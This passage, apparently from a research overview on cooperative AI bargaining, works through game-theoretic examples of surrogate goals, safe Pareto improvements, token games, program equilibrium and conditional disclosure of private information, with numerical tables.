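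Suppose that arming costs 0.08, that an armed challenger wins 40% of wars and an unarmed one never wins, and that war destroys 40% of the prize. War is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to an armed challenger. The leader can offer 0.24, which every challenger accepts, or offer nothing and risk a war. In equilibrium, the challenger arms 37.5% of the time, the leader offers nothing a third of the time, and war breaks out in 12.5% of disputes.

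If war destroys only 20% of the prize, war is worth 0.32 to an armed challenger. The challenger now arms about 62% of the time. The leader responds by offering nothing only one time in four, which is less often than before, but the chance of war still rises to about 15%.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Chance of arming | Chance of war | Average spending on arms | Average war damage | Total waste |
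|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 62% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

In this model, everything saved on destruction goes into arms, so the total waste equals the cost of arming however mild war becomes, as long as arming remains worthwhile. Milder war does change how the payoff is divided. In the example, the challenger's expected payoff rises from 0.16 to 0.24 and the leader's falls from 0.76 to 0.68, so the leader would have good reason to oppose making war milder.

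Some of the model's other results are counterintuitive. When arming becomes more expensive, the leader makes more low offers and war becomes more common, unless arming is so expensive that nobody does it. When only armed challengers are helped to win, more challengers arm, but the leader makes fewer low offers and war becomes rarer.

Political scientists have long debated this kind of moral hazard. In the literature that Meirowitz and colleagues review, Kuperman argues that tensions in the former Yugoslavia escalated largely because groups there expected the West to intervene. Cetinyan replies that expected help should mainly change the terms of a settlement, not the chance of war. The model partly supports both, since milder war improves the challenger's terms and also makes war more likely.

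Reconstruction aid cannot discourage parties from arming if they receive it regardless of what they did before the war. A softening agreement could instead protect only those who meet its conditions, but the relevant behaviour may have taken place long before anyone checks.

### Kovarik's objections to surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to keep demands from rising, because an agent that fears the harmless threat as much as the real one should respond to both the same way. The game theorist Vojta Kovarik, whose critique DiGiovanni cites, objects that this safeguard applies only within the dispute. For the agreement to work fully as intended, the principals and their agents would also have to behave outside the dispute as if surrogate goals did not exist.

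Kovarik illustrates the problem with bandits who stop a merchant's caravan. If the bandits are armed, each side gets 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists, so the caravan gives in. The caravan then promises to treat unarmed bandits exactly as it treats armed ones. If the bandits leave their weapons at home and the caravan gives in, each side gets 4.

But the merchant still decides what orders to give the caravan. Resisting unarmed bandits brings the merchant 9 and leaves the bandits with −1, so the merchant orders the caravan to resist everyone. The caravan keeps its promise to treat all bandits alike, but the bandits would have done better as farmers, which is worth 1 to them. If the bandits expect this and can visibly commit to carrying weapons before the merchant gives the orders, they will do so, and both sides will get 3 again.

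This can happen without the merchant planning it. Once toughness stops leading to disasters, owners might come to prefer tougher agents without knowing why. Even if nobody's preferences change, owners who happen to have tough agents may prosper and others may copy them, much as high demands spread in the worked game.

One reply is to limit what the principals can adjust. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal could pay its representative according to the payoffs of the modified game. Suppose two companies each hire a lawyer under such a contract. The lawyers may know that a breakdown wouldn't harm their clients, but it would still cost the lawyers money, so they ignore their clients' pleas never to give in. This works if each company keeps its usual lawyer. But a company that can tell which lawyers are aggressive may respond to the contract by picking a fiercer one.

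Another reply is to strengthen the promise. The bandits could insist that the caravan work out what it would do if all bandits came armed, and do exactly that even when they come unarmed. A merchant who keeps this promise cannot order more resistance later. Keeping it could also help the merchant's business, since bandits would come unarmed to that merchant's caravans and armed to everyone else's. But the promise is hard to check, because once unarmed robbery is common, a world in which all bandits are armed may be so remote that neither side knows what the merchant would have done in it. The promise is more plausible for an AI system that changes its own goals at once and makes all its later decisions with the new ones.

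Kovarik also raises some narrower problems. In repeated disputes, a party may turn down an agreement that would benefit it, to look tough and get a better offer next time. An agent whose surrogate goal makes it dread water guns as much as real ones might waste money campaigning against water guns. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes the reverse problem. Observers judge an agent's goals partly by its behaviour, so they may doubt that an agent holds a surrogate goal if it spends nothing on it. Some spending might make the goal credible, but it would take resources away from what the principal values.

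The objection is that the same agreement can succeed in an isolated dispute and fail in a market where owners keep replacing their agents. This does not show that surrogate goals never work, and Kovarik does not claim that it does.

### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

DiGiovanni's research agenda asks what a party would have to show about its demands before others could safely join an agreement with it. The agenda proposes two candidate conditions, with provisional definitions:

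- **Participation independence:** the party makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the agreement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the party makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

An agent can be participation independent and still inflate its demands. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource from every opponent, whether or not that opponent has agreed to soften conflicts. The agent is participation independent, because an opponent could not have got a lower demand by refusing the agreement. But if the agent chose 60% because it expected most opponents to agree, and would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that this opponent would refuse, it violates foreknowledge independence.

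Under participation independence, a party's demands do not depend on whether the other side joins, so the other side cannot weaken its bargaining position by joining. The programs studied by DiGiovanni and colleagues meet this condition automatically, because the parties write them independently and the renegotiation clause leaves each program's original demand unchanged.

Suppose both sides in the worked game can count on a fallback that gives each of them 0.3 after a clash. This is the least that either side gets in any outcome without waste, and DiGiovanni and colleagues use the same floor to limit what a renegotiation program needs to concede. With this floor, nobody gains by forcing a clash with an opponent who is certain to demand high, since giving in also brings 0.3. But demanding high is no longer risky either. If both sides always demand high for that reason, each gets 0.3, compared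 with 0.46 before the fallback existed. This is consistent with the proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who compare a given program with the same program plus a willingness to renegotiate, not with the program its author would have written if renegotiation were impossible.

A party can refuse the fallback to any opponent that bargains harder with parties that offer it than with parties that don't. This deters opponents from singling out parties that soften, though how well it works depends on beliefs about those who refuse to take part. The rule does not exclude an opponent that has become equally tough with everyone.

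Foreknowledge independence would rule out that kind of toughness too. DiGiovanni's main argument for it concerns parties that stay outside the agreement. Suppose an agent has adjusted to a softened clash worth 0.2, so it demands high two-thirds of the time, and then meets an outsider that still demands high one time in five. Their demands clash 13% of the time, up from 4% under the agent's old demands, and the agent loses the full 0.5 in each clash because the outsider has not agreed to soften it. A foreknowledge-independent agent would have kept its old demands, so the attempt to soften conflicts could not have made a clash with the outsider more likely.

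Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. DiGiovanni reports that some consider it important, but acknowledges that the precise argument for it is less clear than the one for participation independence.

### What each condition would ask of AI developers

To show participation independence, a developer would have to let others verify how its agent would have bargained if they had refused the agreement. If the agent's program is readable, they could check this in the code. If not, it might be enough to show that the agent has a surrogate goal and does all the bargaining itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating this possibility.

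Foreknowledge independence would probably also constrain the order in which a developer makes decisions. In the example of Alice and Bob, suppose Bob first decides how tough his agent should be and adds the surrogate goal afterwards. Bob knows that if the agent refuses Alice, she will only burn her own money, so he can choose an agent that never yields. If Bob instead installs the surrogate goal first and lets the agent decide how to respond to threats, the agent will treat the burnt money as just as bad as hostile advertisements, so it will have no more reason to refuse Alice than it would without the surrogate goal.

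The condition could apply to decisions made years before any dispute. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's warning that if someone plans to hand their resources to an AI system with a surrogate goal in 20 years, it would be a problem if the plan changed many of their decisions in the meantime, including decisions about how to train AI systems. A developer could train a model to negotiate harder, or release the tougher of two models, long before anyone installs a surrogate goal.

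DiGiovanni's agenda leaves open which bargaining decisions developers would have to postpone until their agents have surrogate goals. If foreknowledge independence proves necessary, it may be too late to add a surrogate goal to an agent that is already built, because people who lose nothing when threats against that goal are carried out will already have decided how stubbornly the agent bargains.

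## Agreements that require no report of intentions

A developer that has to show what its agent would otherwise have demanded has the same problem as the drivers in Chicken. Either driver can claim "I would have kept going", and nobody can disprove it. One kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI) removes the need for such claims. The parties replace their dispute with a new game that has the same strategic structure but is at least as good for everyone in every case, and then play it. A party that would have stood firm in the old game should stand firm in the new one, so nobody has to say beforehand what they would have done.

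### The same game with better outcomes

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's desert dispute, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, agree to send leaders instead of armies, and their commissions treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. Without the agreement, an unarmed country that meets an armed one loses 5, and having an army is better whatever the other country does. So both arm by default, and each has only to decide whether to demand the desert.

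| Who demands the desert | Value with armies | Value with leaders, as the commissions count it | Value with leaders, to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under the agreement, each country is better off by 4 if both demand the desert, and no worse off otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, where each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can sign without knowing or agreeing on how likely a clash is.

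The formal definition needs two terms. An action is strictly dominated if the same player has another action that brings it more, whatever the others do. Removing all such actions, and then any that become dominated as a result, leaves the reduced game. Two games are isomorphic if it is possible to match each player's actions in one with its actions in the other so that, for every player *i* and every outcome,

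new payoff = *m*<sub>i</sub> × old payoff + *b*<sub>i</sub>, where *m*<sub>i</sub> is greater than 0.

Such a change, like a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, alters the numbers but not how each player ranks the outcomes and all gambles over them. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's definition, a new game is an isomorphism SPI on an old one if the two reduced games are isomorphic, no player does worse in any outcome than in the matching outcome of the old game, and at least one player does better in at least one outcome. In the desert example, the commissions' figures keep the game's structure the same, and the countries' own figures show the improvement.

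The guarantee depends on two assumptions about how people or agents play:

- **Dominated actions don't matter.** Players never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing it does not change how they play the rest of the game.
- **Isomorphic games are played alike.** If two reduced games are isomorphic, players choose matching actions in both.

Neither assumption predicts who will give way. To show that the two are compatible, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each player has a book that recommends an action for every kind of reduced game. A player who always reduces the game and then follows the book's recommendation will satisfy both assumptions, even if the recommendation is poor.

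Both assumptions can fail. A player who can make further binding commitments, or who expects to meet the same opponent again, may have reason to choose a dominated action. The names of the actions can matter too. If a commission finds it less provocative to send a leader than an army, it may demand the desert more often even though its instructions give the two clashes the same value. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as part of the game, but then the two games may no longer match.

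Sometimes one party can bring about an SPI alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource and each chooses between two projects. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and tell the robot to choose between projects as it would have before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose.

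### Token games

It is hard to prove to outsiders that what a commission cares about has changed. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem with token games, in which the players only make announcements. For example, each player might write a word on a piece of paper, and both reveal their words at the same time. The words have no effect in themselves, but the players have already committed to produce a particular real outcome for each pair of words, and anyone can check that they do.

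Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later work illustrates this with Chicken with Concede, a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, giving the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default it never concedes. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. If one driver can pay the other, they can share the difference.

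| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 |

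Every original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. Since no original payoff that survives is above 5, nobody loses.

The drivers agree to keep a 5 in 12 chance of a crash because replacing it with a good outcome could make the agreement unsafe. If they got 4 each whenever both announced "dare", announcing "dare" would be best whatever the other driver did, so both would always do it. A driver that would have won 5 in the original game would then get only 4. The actual token game avoids this by halving every difference between payoffs, which makes a crash less bad but also reduces the advantage of winning over mutual swerving. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six in both games, but its average payoff rises from about 2.67 in the original game to 3.83 in the token game.

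This is also why a driver cannot misreport intentions under the agreement. "Dare" is a move in the new game, with its own risks, rather than a statement about what the driver would have done in the old one.

Token games do not always need payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* describes two countries that dispute a newly navigable seaway. One possible default result gives the winner 5 and the loser 0. The token game changes these payoffs to 5 and 2 on average, using a lottery between two outcomes that the countries would never have reached on their own. One outcome gives 8 to the first country and −1 to the second, and the other does the reverse. If the first country wins the token game, the lottery selects the outcome that favours it with probability 2/3.

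An SPI cannot leave any player worse off than it would otherwise have been, which rules out some agreements that would benefit every player on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the players might end up with payoffs of 4 and 0, or 0 and 4. If both results are equally likely, each player's expected payoff is 2, and both would gain on average from a third outcome that gives them 3 each. No SPI can provide this, because the player that would have received 4 would lose by it. To agree on the third outcome, the players would have to agree about the odds, and each might then claim that it had expected to win.

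### Burning, paying and betting

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later work extends token games by letting the players also commit to destroy some of their own gains, pay each other, or trade with an outsider.

Destroying gains, which economists call burning money, can help because raising one player's payoff may raise the other's by more than the structure of the game allows. In one example, the new game has to raise player 1's payoff in a certain outcome from 4 to 5 while leaving player 2's at 0, but every way of giving player 1 more than 4 also gives player 2 more than 0. The players therefore choose an outcome worth 5 to each, and player 2 destroys its 5. If player 2 kept the 5, the actions that lead to that outcome would become more attractive to it, and it might play differently.

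In two-player games, this method works if every outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions is inefficient, meaning that the players could jointly improve on it. It also works if only one efficient pair of payoffs survives and that pair is the best result for a player who could also have done worse. If a game has no SPI with an ordinary token game, burning money can create one, but it will help only one of the players.

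Payments help much more often, and they can create an SPI even in a game with no dominated actions. Suppose the first driver in ordinary Chicken gets 6 for winning, while the second still gets 5. The highest total payoff is now 7, reached only when the first driver wins. The drivers can agree that if the second wins the token game, the first will dare, the second will swerve, and the first will pay the second 4. The second driver then gets 5, the same as for winning, and the first gets 2 instead of 1. Applying the same rule to all the first driver's payoffs turns each *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2. The second driver's payoffs stay the same, so it gains nothing but has no reason to object.

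Payments do not help in the symmetric version, where winning is worth 5 to either driver. Every outcome except a crash already has the same total of 6, so the drivers have nothing to share. Here they can sell a bet on their own behaviour:

1. The drivers commit to swerve in reality, whatever they announce, which gives them 3 each.
2. They sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both announce "dare" and nothing otherwise. They divide the price equally.
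3. They play the token game. If only one announces "dare", the other pays it 2, so they end up with 5 and 1. If both do, each pays the outsider 12 and ends up with −9, as if they had crashed.

Instead of crashing, the drivers pay the outsider what they would have lost in a crash, so they face the same risks as before, plus a fixed gain from the sale. If the outsider expects each driver to announce "dare" one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3. At that price, each driver gains 1/3 whatever happens, and their combined average payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows.

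The scheme works only if the players make no other commitments before they sell the security, because they could otherwise push up the price by making disaster more likely. Suppose the outsider sees the first driver commit to announcing "dare" every time, while the second still does so one time in six. The security is now worth 4, and the first driver's half of the price is 2 instead of 1/3. Its average result in the token game does not change, because daring and swerving are equally good for it in the mixed equilibrium. The second driver's average payoff, including its half of the price, falls from 3 to about 1.33.

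An owner that trains an unusually stubborn agent before the sale may have made such a commitment in practice, even without signing anything. A buyer might not mind, because the price can reflect the higher risk, but the other player would.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add two conditions. The buyer profits from a clash, so it must be unable to influence how the players behave. The players must also not learn from the price how likely others think a clash is. They can ensure this by leaving the money with a third party until the game is over. If no outsider is willing to estimate the probability of a clash, two separate groups of players can exchange securities instead.

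If the buyer thinks every surviving outcome is possible, this method fails only if all those outcomes have the same total and no discarded outcome has a higher one. It assumes that the players can afford to pay, and two parties that have promised an outsider the full cost of an imaginary war may be very tempted to default.

### How often an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested every method except outside bets on random two-player games. They generated 350,000 games, 50,000 of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, and drew each payoff independently between 0 and 1. They then removed dominated actions, used a computer to search for SPIs, and recorded the best one for each method, meaning the one that would increase the combined payoff most if every surviving outcome were equally likely.

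| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain in combined payoff | Games in which both can gain but prefer different SPIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 | 2.7% |
| One fixed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 5.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 3.2% |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 3.2% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 8.4% |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0.2% |
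| New goals, with copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 0.7% |
| New goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 7.4% |

*"New goals" refers to the method in the desert dispute. "Copied actions" means that the representatives may treat several copies of one action as different actions with different values.*

Token games with payments do far better than anything else, but in 71% of the games where they succeed, only one player gains from the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). The other player loses nothing by agreeing but may refuse in the hope of getting a share of the gain. The rules do not allow a share that would change the structure of the game.

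The results also depend on which actions the players will certainly avoid. If they also avoid any action that a random mixture of other actions always beats, token games with payments succeed in 51.6% of games and ordinary token games in 13.5%. Results were similar with normally distributed payoffs.

These figures are useful for comparing the methods, but they do not show how many real disputes have an SPI. Real disputes have far more structure than random numbers. In most of them, for instance, a fight is bad for both sides, and an SPI needs such an outcome to improve on. On the other hand, the computer knew every payoff exactly, and the parties to a real dispute may not.

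### When the payoffs are private

The parties no longer have to report what they would have done, but they still have to agree on what every outcome is worth to each of them. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the new game has the same structure as the original or improves every outcome. A party can therefore gain by lying earlier, about what outcomes are worth to it, while the parties are building the new game.

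In the desert dispute, a country that lies about how bad war would be for it gives its commission the same false figure. Suppose war would be worth −3 to Aliceland, but Aliceland claims it would be worth 0.5, and Bobbesia believes this. Aliceland tells its commission to value a clash between leaders at 0.5. The commission then does best by always demanding the desert, since it gets 0.5 instead of 0 if Bobbesia also demands the desert, and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia doesn't. Bobbesia's commission gives way to avoid a clash that it values at −3. Aliceland gets 2, twice what it would expect in the symmetric equilibrium with honest figures. Bobbesia has no reason to refuse the agreement, because if the claim were true, Bobbesia would have had to give way in the original dispute as well.

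Smaller lies can also benefit the liar. Suppose the drivers in Chicken with Concede agree to raise both drivers' payoffs by the same amount in every outcome. Conceding increases the best total from 6 to 8, so each driver gains 1. If the second driver claims that conceding would be worth −1 to it instead of 0, the best total appears to be 7. The drivers then agree on a gain of only 0.5 each, but the first driver has to transfer an extra 1 to the second to make up for the invented loss. If both announce "swerve", the second driver really gets 4.5 instead of 4, and the first gets 3.5. The lie leaves the second driver worse off only if both announce "dare", when it gets −8.5 instead of −8.

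The agreement is also no longer safe, though the first driver cannot see this. Under the second driver's true payoffs, the new game is no longer isomorphic to the old one, because two announcements of "dare" are now relatively worse for the second driver. The drivers are therefore not guaranteed to play the two games alike, which safety requires.

No published result on isomorphism SPIs appears to cover private payoffs. The theorems about burning, payments and bets all assume a known payoff table. Fey and Ramsay's limits also apply to building the game, because the parties report their types when they build it. When strong and weak sides value war differently and war is not costly enough, no voluntary agreement can guarantee peace unless the surrogate outcome depends on real strength.

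The closest work is probably *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), which deals with threats rather than token games. It calculates how much bargaining strength a target loses by making the harmless threat cheaper to carry out, so that a threatener with unknown costs will choose it. Under the Nash bargaining rule, the target gives up *α*(*T* − *C*)/2, where *T* is the harm to the target, *C* is the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat, and *α* is the threat's credibility from 0 to 1. If the credibility is 0.5, making the threat $40 cheaper costs the target $10 in concessions. The target accepts this loss because it doesn't know the threatener's true costs, but accepting it does nothing to make the threatener reveal them.

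### Choosing between several improvements

Even when everyone knows the payoffs, a game may have more than one SPI, and the parties may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They imagine a second agreement, under which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert whenever both leaders demand it. Both agreements replace war with something better for both countries, but Aliceland prefers the second and Bobbesia prefers the first.

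The choice can also bring back the question that SPIs were meant to avoid. In Chicken with Concede, the drivers could use either the rule 0.5*v* + 2.5 or the rule that raises every payoff by 1:

| Announcements | Original payoffs | Rule 0.5*v* + 2.5 | Rule *v* + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −8, −8 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 6 |
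| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

A driver that expects to win prefers the second rule, which gives it 6 instead of 5, while one that fears a crash prefers the first. A driver should choose the second rule if its chance of winning is greater than its chance of losing plus six times the chance that both dare. Since only the driver knows what it expects, it can claim to be confident of winning and ask for a larger share of the gain in return for accepting the first rule. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that these beliefs are private and that the parties may misstate them, but their measurements of how hard it is to select an SPI assume that everyone knows what each SPI is worth to everyone else.

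On that assumption, payments make agreement harder, because they let the parties move gains from one to the other. In random games where both players could gain from a token game with payments, they preferred different SPIs about 63% of the time. With new goals for representatives and no payments, the players preferred different SPIs only about 3% of the time. However, the token game with payments is also the method that most often produces an SPI.

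But the stakes are lower than in the original dispute, because a party that fails to get its favourite SPI can still gain from another. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could instruct its representative to accept whichever SPI the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In disputes like the one over the desert, even the most compliant party would then avoid war. If both sides are equally compliant, they need a way to break the tie, and in a symmetric dispute a symmetric agreement is an obvious choice.

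This advice protects a party from conflict, but an opponent that expects the party to follow it can take nearly all of the gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues found a partial solution for programs that can renegotiate. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, without first agreeing on a particular SPI. They also proved that renegotiation guarantees no more than this.

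### The justification gap

An SPI is better for everyone than the default, but a party may have other options. Aliceland's parliament could leave the decision to its commission, or sign the agreement to send leaders. It could also order the commission to send the army whatever Bobbesia does, and make sure that Bobbesia knows. If Bobbesia gives way, Aliceland gets 2, compared with an average of 1 under the agreement in the symmetric equilibrium. The SPI is certain to be at least as good as leaving the decision to the commission, but it may not be better than the order to attack. If both parliaments give that order, they get the war that the agreement would have prevented.

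Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. DiGiovanni states more formally that, no matter how the representatives play, everyone does at least as well in the new game as in the original one, but someone might do better in another game that the parties could have told their representatives to play.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that signing can be an equilibrium. Each country can give the instruction "send a leader if the other side's instruction matches this one, and otherwise demand the desert with the army". Neither country then gains by changing only its own instruction, as long as the default gives each at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. But there are usually many equilibria, including some that favour one side, so the proof does not show that the countries will choose this one.

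One proposed answer is to find a change that improves on every instruction the parties might give, not just the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues pursue this with renegotiation programs. For example, Aliceland could keep its order to attack and add a clause that replaces war with something milder if Bobbesia has given the same order and added a similar clause. The order to attack would then no longer be an alternative to the SPI, because it would have an improved version of its own. One must still show that each party would rather add the clause than leave it out.

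Oesterheld also suggests "decision factorization", in which a party first adopts the surrogate goal and only then decides whether to make any other commitments. Bob could use the same order to keep his agent from becoming tougher. It is hard to show that a party really decided in that order, since Aliceland's parliament may have settled on a hard line years earlier, with the agreement in mind.

In the desert example, this approach would also leave binding threats to the commission, since the commission is the one that treats a clash of leaders as a war. But Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions cannot make further commitments. If they could, a dominated action might matter, and the commissions might play the two games differently.

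## Programs that disclose private information conditionally

Software agents may be able to make richer commitments than the commissions in the desert dispute. If agents can read each other's code, each can make its promises depend on the others' promises. An agent may also be able to prove facts about itself that a human negotiator could only assert. Proof matters most for misreporting, because the impossibility results assume that a weak side can make any report that a strong side can.

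### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the others as text before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to the public. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1. Suppose instead that both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise, refuse". Both programs share, and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program refuses,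 and the programmer who deviated gets at most 1.

The same method works in any game. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each gets at least its threat point. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems. To sustain an outcome, everyone submits the same program text, which lists each player's part in the outcome and the harshest punishment for each player. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player.

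Promises that depend on other promises can be circular. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. Suppose the first will go if and only if the second goes, and the second will go if and only if the first stays at home. Then no outcome fits both promises. If instead each will go if and only if the other does, two outcomes fit, since they could both go or both stay at home.

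*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids the problem by making each promise depend on the text of the other promise, not on the action that results from it. If two shops each promised to charge $50 less than whatever the other ends up charging, neither would have a price. A shop can instead advertise that it will match any price its rival has printed. In the paper's model, each player picks a commitment device, which is anything that selects an action in response to the other player's device, such as a program or a lawyer with fixed instructions. Players can also decline to commit and play the original game.

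Their theorem covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's because the players can randomize together. In one of their games, two sides can each fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If the sides choose independently, the best symmetric plan is for each to give way with probability 3/8, and each then gets about 3.1 on average. If a shared coin toss decides which side gives way, each gets 5 on average.

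The sides can toss the coin without an outsider. Each puts a random number between 0 and 1 in its device. The devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part, and use the remainder to choose the outcome. If one side draws its number fairly, the other cannot influence the result. The same method could run the weighted lottery of a softening agreement. To give the stronger side a 0.8 chance of winning, for example, the devices would award it the prize whenever the remainder was below 0.8. But the sides would still have to agree on that probability.

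### Why private information brings back the truth-telling constraint

The theorem assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs, but Kalai and colleagues also show that players can use devices to share information. In their example, a treasure lies in one of three places, and two people must meet there to dig it up. Each lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there. They cannot talk, and without devices they succeed at most two-thirds of the time.

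With devices, they always succeed, because each person's choice of device reveals to the other device whether the treasure is at that person's home. Someone who has the treasure at home picks a stubborn device, which stays put. Someone without it picks a flexible one, which goes to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is also flexible.

Neither person has a reason to mislead the other, because both want to dig up the treasure. But in a dispute over a prize, a weak side would submit the device that a strong side would choose.

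Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that when players have private information and make conditional commitments after learning their own types, they can reach exactly those payoffs that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational. A payoff is feasible if some plan of action produces it. Interim individual rationality is a participation constraint. It requires that each player, knowing its own type but not the others', expect at least as much as it would get if the others punished it.

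In the two-strength example, the harshest punishment is war, so a strong side must expect to get at least 0.53 and a weak side at least 0.23. An arbitrator faces the same constraints, so devices that can read each other's promises, but not each other's strength, can match an arbitrator but not do better. One dispute in six still ends in war unless the sides have a harmless contest that depends on real strength.

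### How silence gives a weak party away

If a strong side can prove its strength, misrepresentation may stop being a problem. As DiGiovanni and Clifton recount, Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that parties who can prove their private information will often reveal all of it, including the unfavourable parts. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose one party's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and its opponent will give it a share equal to the opponent's estimate of that chance. If the party proves nothing, the estimate is 0.5.

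1. A party with a chance of 0.8 gains by proving it.
2. Silence now means 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, so the estimate for a silent party falls to 0.4, and a party with a chance of 0.6 gains by proving it.
3. The estimate for a silent party falls to 0.3, and a party with a chance of 0.4 also proves it.
4. Only the weakest type has nothing to gain by speaking, so its silence gives it away.

This works without any promises, but the opponent must know that the party could have proved its strength. Suppose that half of all parties have no means of proof. A silent party may then be one of them, and the opponent's estimate of its chance settles at about 0.43. A party with a chance of 0.2 or 0.4 can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that cannot prove anything. Unravelling can also stop early if proving strength takes a lot of resources.

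A third obstacle arises when the evidence also reveals something an opponent could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier and longer version of their paper, analyses a dispute in which country 1 offers to divide a territory and country 2 can accept or go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 could attack it whether or not there is a war. Inspectors who measured country 2's strength would also discover where the weak point is.

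If everyone knows that country 1 is weak, it again offers 0.38 under the figures from the two-strength example. A strong country 2 expects 0.68 from war, so it refuses and fights. Suppose that if country 1 attacks the weak point, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.10, but if country 1 attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.08. Country 1 will not attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.015 on average.

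If a strong country 2 lets the inspectors in, country 1 raises its offer to 0.68 but then attacks the weak point, so country 2 ends up with 0.58. Country 2 does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting. If it could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would lose nothing by doing so.

The usual unravelling argument relies on everyone wanting to look stronger. In work that DiGiovanni and Clifton cite, Hagenbach and colleagues proved that full disclosure is guaranteed if there is no cycle of types in which each would like to pass for the next. Strength alone creates no such cycle, because no strong side wants to look weak. The location of the weak point does create one, because a country with a weak point in the north would like its rival to look for it in the south, and vice versa.

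Being free to choose which facts to disclose doesn't always help. In another example, a village's warriors camp somewhere on a mountain, and those who camp higher are tougher. An attacker wants to land paratroopers near the camp, while the village wants them to land as far up the mountain as possible. If the camp is low, the village does better to say nothing, because the attacker will then guess a higher position. With the example's figures, about 62% of possible camps are low enough that the village stays silent, and all of those villages end up fighting.

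### The theorem on conditional disclosure

Country 2 would let the inspectors in if country 1 had first bound itself to make a good offer and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton built a general theory from this idea. Their commitment game has four steps:

1. Each party learns its own type, and everyone knows how likely each type is.
2. All parties submit their devices at the same time.
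3. Each device reads the others and decides, for each of the other parties, whether to disclose its owner's type.
4. The devices choose actions, which may depend on the disclosed types and on a random signal that nobody controls.

To support a chosen target outcome, the parties use devices with two rules:

- **Disclosure:** disclose the owner's type to another party if that party has submitted the agreed device. Otherwise, tell that party nothing.
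- **Action:** if all the others have submitted the agreed devices, carry out the owner's part in the target outcome for the types disclosed. Otherwise, punish whoever has not.

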